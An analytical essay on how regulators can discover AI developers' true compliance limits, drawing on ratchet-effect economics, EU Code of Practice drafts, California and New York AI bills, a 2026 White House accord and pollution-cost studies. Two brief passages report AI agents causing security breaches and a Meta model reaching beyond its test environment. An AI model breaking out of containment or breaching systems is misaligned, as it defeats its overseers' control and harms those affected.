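Small exaggerations defeat the regulator. A developer that reveals itself fully earns no surplus in the second period, because the regulator then knows how little it needs to pay. If the developer instead acts slightly less efficient than it is, it loses almost nothing now, because its choice is still close to its best one, and it gains more later. Suppose understating its limit by x days costs a developer x² thousand dollars this year and saves it 10x thousand next year. Understating by one day costs $1,000 and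 saves $10,000, and the developer gains most by understating by five days.

Higher rewards for efficient firms don't solve this, because a reward large enough to stop them exaggerating their costs would also attract slightly less efficient firms, which could imitate them in the first period, collect the reward and quit before the second. So some firms with different levels of efficiency have to behave alike, which economists call *pooling*. Laffont and Tirole found that when the regulator is only slightly unsure about a firm's efficiency, the best first-period scheme involves a lot of pooling. A regulator in this position might see several developers comply with a 30-day wait, although some could accept 35 days and others 40.

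If the regulator could commit for both periods, its best plan would be to offer the same scheme twice and ignore what it learned in the first period. Laffont and Tirole thought this unrealistic for many regulators, because one administration can't bind the next. A developer negotiating with a sympathetic government likewise has to worry that the next government won't keep to the deal.

### Safety methods that firms hold back, or push on their rivals

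A firm can lower the cost of a safety method through its own research, but it may prefer not to if the regulator will require any method that becomes cheap enough.

Car makers are the classic case. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) cites analysts who claimed that car makers delayed US emission standards for several years in the 1970s by deliberately slowing their work on the technology. California adopted requirements for zero-emission vehicles in 1990 and rolled back the schedule several times because few commercially feasible vehicles met them. Neither episode proves that the companies held back on purpose, since the technology may simply have been difficult.

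*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models such rules. By Puller's account, it shows that an industry that chooses its research jointly has a reason to invest too little if the regulator can't commit to a standard and doesn't know what the industry could invent. The regulator's threat to enforce a rule is weak because enforcement can be quite costly to society when firms haven't made the investments the rule requires, as Kleit (1988) points out in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*.

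Puller calculated how large this effect could be. In his model, the regulator announces a standard, firms decide how much to spend on cheaper ways to meet it, and the regulator then revises it. With one firm and a regulator that can't commit to the announced standard, the firm does no research, and regulation achieves 83% of the possible improvement in welfare, compared with 98% when the regulator can commit.

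No one in this model has private information. The developer influences the rule by not developing the method, so asking it to disclose what it knows wouldn't help. An inspector might find a cheap safety test that a developer had hidden, but couldn't find one that the developer had never tried to build.

Competition can reverse the incentive. If one of two firms holds back, the other can develop the method, and the regulator will then impose a standard that costs the first firm more. This strategy, called *raising rivals' costs*, can make a firm want a stricter rule for itself. With two firms, regulation achieves 99% of the possible improvement even without commitment.

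Puller gives the example of Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency rules. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool thought it could use regulation to its advantage.

The oil company Unocal went further in 1991, when it showed California's air regulator research suggesting that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply. It did not mention that it had applied for a patent, which could add to other refiners' costs. Later that year, the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with the patent. Unocal announced in 1995 that it would collect royalties, and courts ruled that it could charge other refiners 5.75 cents a gallon for infringing. The Federal Trade Commission later accused Unocal of concealing its plans to collect royalties so that it would get the standards it wanted.

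*For Safety or Profit?* (2019) finds related behaviour in domestic health and safety standards, where companies secured stricter rules on their own products by choosing which scientific information to provide.

A leader gains from this only if its rivals can't easily copy the method. When Puller assumed that 80% of each firm's technology spilled over to the other, both stopped innovating. In some of his cases, where one firm has moderately higher compliance costs, there is more innovation when the regulator can't commit than when it can. His results depend on the equations he chose, and he doesn't claim they hold generally.

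For AI developers, these incentives have to be inferred. Suppose a developer found a cheap way to monitor the models it uses internally. If a short paper could describe the method, rivals could copy it, so a mandatory standard would give the developer little advantage and might lead to stricter demands on it. The developer would then have a reason to keep quiet, although publishing might improve its reputation. If the method needed computing power that only the largest companies have, the developer might recommend it widely to regulators. A regulator would learn that the developer could afford the recommended method, but not whether anyone else could or whether the developer had a better one.

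### What people do in the laboratory

These models assume that firms work out the best strategy and expect everyone else to do the same. *Gaming against managers in incentive systems* (Cooper, Kagel and colleagues, 1999) tested this for the ratchet effect in China, where some managers had dealt with real planners. The study compared students with these managers, ordinary payments with payments five times as large, and neutral instructions with ones that mentioned planners and managers.

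Players moved towards pooling, as the theory predicts, but only gradually and never completely. A regulator may therefore learn more from its early offers than the theory implies, at least from inexperienced firms. The larger payments significantly increased strategic play at the start. Frontier developers have far more at stake and can hire experienced negotiators, so they would probably learn to play strategically faster than these players did.

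*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* reports another experiment, which found substantial ratchet effects when one principal, such as an employer, dealt with one agent, such as a worker, and couldn't make a binding long-term contract. The effects nearly disappeared when principals or agents could compete after the first stage, whichever side the market favoured.

A worker who can leave for another employer has less reason to fear showing what he can do. A developer that can move its work to another country might also have less reason to fear showing which rules it could accept. The comparison is loose, because the developer might also use the threat of moving to get a weaker rule, and it can't easily escape the rules of a country where it wants to sell.

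The Chinese managers' play developed much as the students' did, so students seem to be a fair guide to how strategic behaviour develops. They are a poorer guide to the effect of experience, because instructions that mentioned planners and managers led the managers to play more strategically but hardly affected the students. Neither group had to answer to shareholders, weigh a lawsuit or deal with the same regulator for years. The experiments show that people hide their abilities when revealing them would leave them worse off, and that larger stakes and competition change how much they do it. But the experiments don't measure what share of AI developers' refusals are strategic.

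## What have successive AI rules and accords shown about developers' limits?

Since 2023, AI developers have had to respond to proposals from the European Union, two American states and the White House. The drafts, amendments and deadlines show what companies objected to, which changes they won and what they then accepted, although none of these governments set out to find developers' limits.

The most detailed record of developers' limits concerns the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and further duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. The Code describes one way to meet these duties. A company can refuse to sign it, but must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

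Independent experts chaired the drafting for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They published three drafts and took comments on each before releasing the final text in July 2025. The chairs say the work took nine months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reproduces their statement alongside the safety chapter.

In those nine months, the chairs produced only one text that a company could sign. The drafts were closer to non-binding talk than to staged offers, because a company lost nothing by objecting to a clause it would have accepted.

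### How four clauses changed

The chairs (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues) began with the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is especially useful because it has notes on which objections led to which changes. The final safety rules appear in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

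| Clause | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing before release | Required, with most details left open | Required if the company can't show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to test it | Required, unless the model is similarly safe to a compliant one or no qualified evaluator is available |
| Review of the company's safety framework | Every year | Every six months | Every year, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
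| Near misses | Report them to the AI Office | Reporting encouraged | Consider them when identifying risks and reviewing the framework |
| Publication | Safety framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, or similar documents such as model cards | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk |

Outside testing caused the most argument. Providers said that there were too few qualified assessors, that the testing might be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could become a system of prior approval. Other groups wanted stricter testing than the first draft required. The chairs kept the requirement but limited when it applied, and let providers rely on their own tests if they searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor.

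The providers also had a legal argument. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* noted that the AI Act did not provide for such outside audits. A company could therefore object to the clause on principle even if the tests would have been little burden.

Regulators could learn more from providers' fear of prior approval than from their general complaints about burden. Under the first draft, providers would have sent the AI Office their safety reports before releasing a model. They worried that this implied they needed permission, so the chairs moved the deadline to the day of release. If the providers were sincere, they minded a possible veto more than the work of reporting, and the chairs could address that by changing a date. But the change meant that the AI Office lost the chance to read a report before the public could use the model.

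After the third draft came out in March 2025, industry bodies still called outside assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought that the drafts had weakened overall but that companies would now find it harder to opt out of outside assessment. The final text kept the requirement, with the two exemptions described in the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Both exemptions resemble ones in the second draft, so the main concession on this clause came early and the later objections achieved little.

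The chairs started with a review interval of one year, shortened it to six months in the second draft, and had returned to a year by the final text. Comparing only the second draft with the final text would therefore make the change look like a large concession to industry. The chairs may not have been responding to complaints about six months in particular, because the interval was one of many "key performance indicators" in the second draft, and the third draft dropped them all, as LexisNexis (2025) reported.

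The chairs downgraded the duty to report near misses, which are events that almost became serious incidents, because two parts of the first draft contradicted each other, not because anyone had shown that reporting was too burdensome. So not every softened clause is a response to a developer's limit.

The publication clause is the only one of the four that became weaker at each step in the table. Providers told the chairs that publishing full reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, and the chairs accepted model cards instead, the short documents that companies often publish with a new model. In the final version, companies must publish summaries only when this is needed to reduce risk, and models that are "similarly safe or safer" are exempt, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

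A clause that stayed the same isn't proof of acceptance either. The chairs warned that they might not have reached it yet, and companies may ignore a vague clause until somebody makes it precise. Few respondents objected when the first draft called for "meaningful" outside testing after a model's release. The second draft spelled out the details, including "non-restrictive" access for evaluators and legal protection for those acting in good faith. Microsoft then objected that this went far beyond normal practice.

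### Companies signed clauses they had opposed

Microsoft's objections are public because German law requires lobbyists to disclose papers they send to the government. *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, shows that the company sent the economy ministry comments on the second and third drafts in February and April 2025.

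In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft argued that reviews every six months would take safety engineers away from their work to write redundant documents. It wanted updates only after a major change in a model's risks. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the company asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional and to remove the duty to track and report near misses.

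Microsoft got part of what it wanted. The final text includes the kind of risk-based review the company had suggested, but alongside a yearly review rather than replacing one. Companies must still consider near misses in their own assessments. Outside testing is still required, with exemptions.

Microsoft signed the Code anyway, so mandatory outside testing, at least with those exemptions, was within its limit. If the chairs had treated Microsoft's April paper as a statement of its limit, they would have dropped a requirement the company was prepared to accept.

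This shows that a regulator shouldn't read a company's requested amendments as conditions for accepting a rule. To find out which requests are conditions, the regulator has to offer the company a text that leaves some of them out. This doesn't show that Microsoft lied, because it made recommendations in its papers without threatening to refuse, and a company can sincerely prefer a weaker rule while being able to accept a stronger one.

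In *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), the German industry association Bitkom also welcomed the final Code as simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts, but it still warned about difficult risk assessments and heavy paperwork.

### Why separate chapters reveal more than a yes or no

More than two dozen companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the other signatories don't train frontier models. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* explained that the safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers of the most advanced models. A small software company's signature therefore doesn't show how much safety testing it would tolerate.

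Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but complained that the rules could slow approvals, expose trade secrets and depart from EU copyright law.

Elon Musk's company xAI took a third course and signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Stieffatre, in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*, reported that xAI called the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright rules clearly overreached.

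A company that can sign each of three chapters separately has eight possible answers, while a company offered a single document has two. If the Code had been a single document, xAI might have refused all of it, and the Commission could have concluded that Meta and xAI had the same objections. Because the chapters were separate, the Commission could see that xAI would accept the safety rules and objected to the other chapters.

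Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone and chose not to, so its dislike of the copyright rules can't fully explain its refusal. But the Commission still couldn't tell which safety measures Meta objected to, or whether it objected to signing any voluntary code on top of the law. The refusal also didn't show that Meta wouldn't carry out the measures, since the Act applied to it anyway.

A regulator that lets companies sign chapters separately may learn more about their costs but get fewer commitments. Suppose signing the whole Code is worth $10 million to a company because it can expect fewer questions from regulators. The safety chapter would cost it $3 million and the copyright chapter $6 million, so it would sign a single document containing both, for a gain of $1 million. If the chapters are separate and each brings half the benefit, the company signs the safety chapter for a gain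 of $2 million and refuses the copyright chapter, which would lose it $1 million.

If the copyright chapter cost $8 million, separation would help the regulator on both counts. The company would refuse a single document that cost it $11 million but would still sign the safety chapter alone. xAI's signature doesn't show which of these situations the Commission was in.

### California's two bills and New York's one

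California's SB 1047 is a clearer case of a company stating terms and then reacting to a revised text. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow written safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down.

In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. Anthropic preferred making companies liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe to having the state enforce detailed standards before any harm occurred. It also opposed creating a new state agency for frontier models.

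Legislators made many but not all of these changes in August. They dropped the new agency and restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain.

If both letters were sincere, Anthropic went from wanting changes to mild approval within a month, without getting everything it had asked for. It came to prefer this bill to no law, but that is a different threshold from its acceptance limit. A company may oppose a bill and still comply without resisting once it becomes law, so Anthropic may well have been able to accept the original version.

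OpenAI's opposition was less informative. In an August 2024 letter, the company argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. No amendment to the safety requirements could have met OpenAI's objection, so the letter did not show how strict a rule the company would accept.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because it selected models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use. Since the bill never became law, no developer had to choose between complying, suing and leaving.

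Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a lighter bill by the same senator, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Before the final vote, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

OpenAI did not endorse it beforehand. Instead, in August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. This request was more useful to a regulator than OpenAI's letter of the year before. OpenAI had just signed the Code, so it was offering to meet requirements it already had to meet elsewhere. Its remaining objection was to doing the same work under several sets of rules.

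California's SB 1047 and SB 53 differed in so many ways that the change in companies' attitudes can't be traced to any one clause. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 didn't require developers to be able to shut down their models or to undergo audits, and it exposed them to much less risk of lawsuits. Also, by September 2025 several developers had agreed to publish or report similar information in Europe, which made SB 53 easier for them to comply with.

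New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

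Developers already preparing to follow California's law conceded little by accepting most of New York's amended act. The exceptions are the clauses that require more than California's law, such as the deadline for reporting a safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York but usually 15 days in California. Once the act takes effect in January 2027, regulators can see whether companies meet the shorter deadline and what they say about its costs.

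California dropped audits in 2025, but new state laws on auditing soon followed. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October 2026 creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

A developer worried about the ratchet effect could take this to confirm that accepting a light rule invites a heavier one. But AI systems had become more powerful by then, and AI agents had caused several security breaches, which the law firm says heightened concern and helped prompt the state laws. Legislators might have wanted audits even if every developer had fought SB 53 to the end.

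### Does signing the White House Accord say anything about limits?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much shorter than any of these laws. President Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page text on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of oversight, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises:

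- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. It also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company can therefore decide for itself what counts as a robust control or an adequate assessment, so the six that signed may have agreed to different amounts of work.

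When a text requires little, a company's signature shows only that it will accept that much, and its actual limit could be much higher. Many developers already had internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring point out, so that part of the Accord may have required almost nothing new of them.

The result is even less informative because all six signed. Like the demand of 40 units in the earlier example, an accord that every company can accept doesn't show which of them could accept stricter terms. One or two companies might have refused to sign a stricter text, which would have shown where the companies differed.

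The companies also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to the cost of the controls. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a largely favourable report in the conservative Western Journal, described the Accord as an attempt to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation". A company facing stricter laws in several states could gain from showing that voluntary oversight works. The Accord itself says only that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense.

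The voluntary safety commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023 should also lower expectations. They came from a similar group of companies, including five of the Accord's six signatories, and already included outside testing of models before release. Part of the Accord added little if the companies kept that promise, and if they didn't, a second promise is weak evidence of what they will do.

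Dated milestones made the Accord somewhat more informative. Officials met the companies on 3 December 2026, with SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, attending in its place. CNA (2026) reported the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

| Date | What the companies undertook |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
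| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day more easily than whether its controls are "robust". If a company misses the date, that is some evidence that the commitment was more burdensome than it expected, or that it never valued the commitment highly. The companies only "aim" to convene the board committee, perhaps because someone objected to a firm date, but the White House has not said so.

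A company can meet every date while conceding little, because it chooses its own auditor and can limit what the auditor sees. Regulators would learn more about its limits from the audit contracts than from the dates. The contracts would show, for example, whether the auditor may inspect models used only inside the company and publish its findings without permission.

### When public positions and lobbying differ

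A company may support regulation in public while asking officials privately for weaker rules. This could mean that the company is acting in bad faith, as critics often conclude, that it changed its mind, or that circumstances changed between the two statements. Sometimes the statements are about different rules and don't conflict.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. A month later, Time magazine published documents it had obtained from the European Commission. They showed that OpenAI had argued in 2022 that the EU's AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, as inherently high-risk.

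The documents don't show whether OpenAI misstated its position. GPT-3 was far less capable than the models that Altman wanted to license, so a company could consistently support light rules for GPT-3 and strict rules for those models. OpenAI also made its private argument before its public one, and ChatGPT was released in between. OpenAI may have become more worried about the risks, or may have seen that regulation was coming and wanted to shape it. A misstatement would be easier to establish if the company had argued for opposite treatment of the same model in the same month.

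Altman probably overstated how ready OpenAI was to leave Europe. During a visit to London in May 2023, he said that the company would try to comply with the EU's law but would cease operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later, he said that it had no plans to leave. The draft law had not changed in between, and OpenAI seems unlikely to have changed its mind so quickly about leaving such a large market. But his first remark was conditional, and he may have meant only that a company can't operate where it can't obey the law.

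Meta's refusal of the EU Code in 2025 and its signature on the Accord in 2026 also look inconsistent, particularly because both texts call for outside assessment. The simplest explanation is that the two texts impose different obligations. The Code has detailed measures, and the AI Office can judge a signatory by them under a binding law, whereas Meta largely judges itself under the Accord. Signing the Accord is therefore almost no evidence of whether Meta could have accepted the Code's heavier obligations. Meta may instead have overstated its objections in 2025 or changed its view. By the time it signed the Accord, it had disclosed an incident in which one of its models reached beyond a test environment.

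The politics of state laws also make it hard to decide whose position counts as a company's. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in initial funding. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, and it continued to campaign against him in 2026. That September, Brockman signed the Accord on OpenAI's behalf.

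His donations were personal, and the group says it wants a single national framework instead of different laws in each state. Someone can hold that view and also favour voluntary audits. The spending shows that at least one senior figure was willing to fight a state law, but not whether he objected to its safety requirements or to a state setting them.

Lobbying can also change the text without revealing developers' limits. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported on an investigation of the EU Code by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process. If the groups are right, some of the concessions reflect how often companies could speak to the drafters rather than how burdensome the clauses would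 have been.

Microsoft's papers suggest a better test than comparing speeches with lobbying. They refer to numbered measures in a dated draft, and the final text shows what became of each one, so a regulator can see whether the company signed without getting the changes it asked for. Most other cases lack some part of this record. Altman's Senate proposal had no draft to compare it with, and OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 named no clause that the company wanted changed.

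### The offers that nobody made

The signatories of the EU Code accepted a yearly review of their safety frameworks. No company had to sign or refuse a version that required a review every six months, so nobody knows whether the signatories would have accepted that or an even more frequent schedule.

Regulators also lack evidence of developers' limits on other terms. SB 53 passed without an audit requirement, so California never learned which developers would have fought a version that included one. New York never enforced a $10 million fine. The White House did not publish a stricter accord that some companies might have turned down.

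The gaps are systematic because drafters tend to remove the terms that draw the loudest objections. Companies therefore seldom have to choose between accepting such a term and walking away, the choice that would reveal the most about their limits. Outside testing in the EU Code is a partial exception. The chairs kept it despite the complaints, and observers can learn more from it than from any other clause.

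A refusal is only partial evidence of a developer's limits. Meta may have refused to sign the Code because it demanded more than the company would accept, or it may have refused strategically to get a weaker text or a weaker law. To find out which, the Commission would have to offer Meta a slightly weaker version and see whether it signed. That might also teach every signatory that refusing wins concessions.

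## How well have offers and negotiation revealed firms' costs in other industries?

Most AI safety rules are too new for anyone to compare what developers said compliance would cost with what they later spent. Economists have made such comparisons for dozens of pollution and workplace safety rules.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared cost forecasts by government agencies, mostly American, for 28 rules with later measurements. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. In a 1999 version of the study, Harrington and colleagues said they left out industry's own forecasts because companies might have overstated their costs on purpose.

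A rule can also cost less than forecast because it achieves less than expected. After the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, limited emissions from coke ovens in 1976, companies spent far less than expected, mainly because they didn't fully comply. Harrington and colleagues found that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they underestimated it. But agencies consistently overestimated the unit costs of rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

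*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) collects other reviews, including those by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), MacLeod and colleagues in the UK, and Hart Hodges, who looked mainly at industry's forecasts. The reviews overlap, since OMB took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues.

| Review | Whose forecasts | Rules compared | Too high | Too low |
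| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harrington and colleagues, total costs | Mostly US agencies | 28 | 14 | 3 |
| Office of Management and Budget | US agencies | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues | UK agencies | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Hodges | Mainly industry | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Simpson doubts that these counts prove the agencies were biased. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the agency forecasts 100. The forecast is right on average, but it is twice the true cost half the time and two-thirds of the true cost the other half, so the average ratio of forecast to cost is 1.33. Unbiased forecasts can also be too high in most cases if a few rules turn out to be extremely expensive. In a sample of 18 rules, Simpson couldn't reject the hypothesis that forecasts were right on average, though individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth to eleven times the later cost.

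Industry's record is harder to explain this way. In one of Simpson's examples, unbiased forecasts are too high 59% of the time. At that rate, the chance of all twelve of Hodges's forecasts being too high is only about 0.2%. Eleven of them were more than double the later cost. However, Hodges didn't pick his cases at random, and Harrington and colleagues criticised a version of this work for sometimes comparing a forecast with a later forecast instead of a measured cost.

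A more recent review, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton's *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2021), examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found no general pattern in agencies' cost estimates. The EPA had probably overestimated unit costs for at least some firms under four of the rules, and underestimated them under at least two. Firms complied with 10 of the 13 rules in ways the EPA had not expected.

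### Sulphur dioxide, and what nobody foresaw

The most cited example is the US program to cut sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Under a 1990 law, power companies needed a permit for each ton they emitted and could trade them. Industry initially forecast that cutting emissions would cost up to $1,500 a ton. Permits sold for about $75 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999, according to Harrington and colleagues.

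The tenfold gap is between the top of the industry's range and the market price of one more ton, so it doesn't show that the industry exaggerated its costs tenfold. The EPA's forecast of the total cost was much closer. Fraas and colleagues report that the program cost $700 million to $900 million a year in 1995 and 1996, while the EPA had forecast $700 million to $1.5 billion.

Some of the gap came from changes that power companies could hardly have predicted. Scrubbers typically removed about 95% of the sulphur from exhaust gas, while engineers had expected 80 to 85%. Plants built for high-sulphur coal turned out to run on a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal, when the estimate had allowed for only 5%. Railway deregulation also made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. Deregulation and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without the law.

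To measure exaggeration, a regulator would have to know what a company believed when it made its forecast, and the later cost doesn't show that. Consider the period when officials were planning to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. Nobody then had a commercial process for making the coolant that later replaced them in most new American car air conditioners, so a company that left this coolant out of its 1986 forecast wasn't lying.

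Harrington and colleagues suggest that a firm may also forecast a high cost because it quotes the price of equipment it could buy today, rather than paying engineers to find a cheaper method for a rule that may never pass. Or the forecast may have been right for the rule as first proposed. If protests delay the rule by several years, companies can use the time to find cheaper methods, which makes their original forecasts look exaggerated.

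With car paint, by contrast, firms were already working on the cheaper method. The EPA expected most plants to meet a limit on toxic fumes by installing costly equipment to clean the exhaust air. But several large manufacturers and their suppliers were developing cleaner paints before the agency issued the rule, and such paints became the main way to comply. This doesn't prove that anyone hid the research, since the EPA knew that cleaner paints would be cheaper but misjudged how quickly they would spread.

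Comparing industry's cost forecast with the agency's for the same rule is a rough way to separate exaggeration from surprise. Neither side could foresee a surprise, so a difference between their forecasts is more likely to come from exaggeration. A 1980 study of five rules by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found that industry overestimated capital costs in four cases and the EPA did so in three, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. According to Simpson, a later study of vehicle and fuel rules also found that the EPA's estimates were usually closer than industry's to the actual price changes.

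This comparison probably understates how much industry exaggerated its costs, because agencies get most of their cost data from the industry they regulate. It suggests that industry's forecasts were worse than the agencies', but the gap varied so much from rule to rule that a regulator couldn't correct for it by cutting every figure by a fixed percentage.

AI regulators could at least start keeping the records that these economists lacked. Fraas and colleagues recommend that regulators plan a later study of a rule's costs when they adopt the rule, because the data are hard to recover afterwards. New York, for example, could ask developers before January 2027 what the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will cost them, and ask again a year later.

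### Strict drafts as opening offers

Ordinary rulemaking in the United States resembles a short series of offers. An agency publishes a draft, takes comments, then issues a final rule. Harrington and colleagues describe a common belief that agencies propose strict drafts and expect to soften them later. Agency staff often defend this practice as a way to press a reluctant industry into revealing its costs.

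Agencies soften their draft rules. One study that Harrington and colleagues cite found cost-lowering changes in all twelve rules it examined. Another, of EPA limits on industrial water pollution between 1972 and 1978, found that the agency loosened the limits and raised its cost estimate at each stage from the contractor's first document to the final rule.

A regulator would see that pattern whether companies were exaggerating their costs or revealing real ones that it had missed. The affected companies wrote most of the comments, including almost all of those on specific costs and limits. They had good reason to point out estimates that were too low, but no reason to point out ones that were too high. So a strict draft may well bring in more data, but most of the corrections will raise the cost estimates.

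Companies lose nothing by objecting, as with the drafts of the EU Code. In an auction, by contrast, a company that overstates its costs can lose a profitable sale.

### How a descending clock auction works

In a *descending clock auction*, a buyer makes a series of falling price offers to many sellers at once. Suppose a government has £800 to spend on cutting pollution. Four factories can each cut 10 tonnes, at a cost per tonne of £12 for factory A, £22 for B, £33 for C and £44 for D. Only the factories know their costs.

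1. The government offers £50 a tonne. All four factories accept, which would cost £2,000, so the government can't afford it.
2. It lowers the price to £40. D leaves because it would lose money. The other three would cost £1,200, which is still too much.
3. It lowers the price to £30, and C leaves. A and B would cost £600, so the auction ends and both receive £30 a tonne.

A factory with a separate owner does best to stay until the price falls below its cost. If B leaves at £40 in the hope of a better offer, it gets nothing, because the price never goes back up. Strategic refusal therefore doesn't work here, although it worked for the low-cost developer in the earlier bargaining example.

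The government learns more about the losers' costs than the winners'. It learns that D's cost is between £40 and £50 and C's is between £30 and £40. It learns only that A and B can do the work for £30 or less, so A keeps its large profit.

The result changes if one company owns both A and B. If it plays honestly, it makes a profit of £180 on A and £80 on B, or £260 in total. But if it withdrew B when the price reached £40, A and C would cost exactly £800, so the auction would end and the company would make £280 from A alone. The government would pay £200 more for the same 20 tonnes, and C would do work that B could have done for a third less.

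### The British auction of 2002

The UK government used an auction of this kind in March 2002 to buy cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. EDF and IETA (2013), an environmental group and an emissions-trading association, call it the world's first. No law required the cuts at the time, so the government offered £215 million to companies that promised to make them.

According to Hansard (2002), the record of the UK Parliament, 34 organisations bid in the final round and took on targets totalling 4,028,176 tonnes. The auction closed at about £53.37 for each tonne of the 2006 target. Companies had to reach a fifth of that target in the first year, two-fifths in the second and so on. Each tonne of the final target therefore meant three tonnes over five years, for which the government paid £17.79 each.

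Companies that beat their targets could sell the surplus as permits. These permits always sold for well below the auction price, and their price had fallen to about £2 a tonne by the time EPRG (2007), an energy research group at Cambridge, reviewed the scheme. In the first two years, the companies cut about four times as much as they had promised.

They could do this so easily mainly because of the baseline, the level from which the government measured each company's cuts. The baseline was normally the company's average emissions for 1998 to 2000, so a company whose emissions had dropped sharply during those years began the scheme well below it.

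The National Audit Office's *The UK Emissions Trading Scheme* (2004) examined the four companies with the largest reductions in the first year, which were to receive £111 million, more than half of the money. Their combined baseline was 13.3 million tonnes, and they had promised to be 2.1 million tonnes below it by 2006. But in 2001, before the scheme began, they had emitted only 10.3 million tonnes, so as a group they could have increased their emissions by almost a million tonnes and still met the final target.

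The government had anticipated part of this problem. Where a company's past emissions were above a legal limit that applied by 2002, the government used the limit instead, which lowered the four companies' combined baseline from 19.4 million tonnes. It didn't go further because it wanted to apply the same principles to everyone and give some credit to companies that had acted early.

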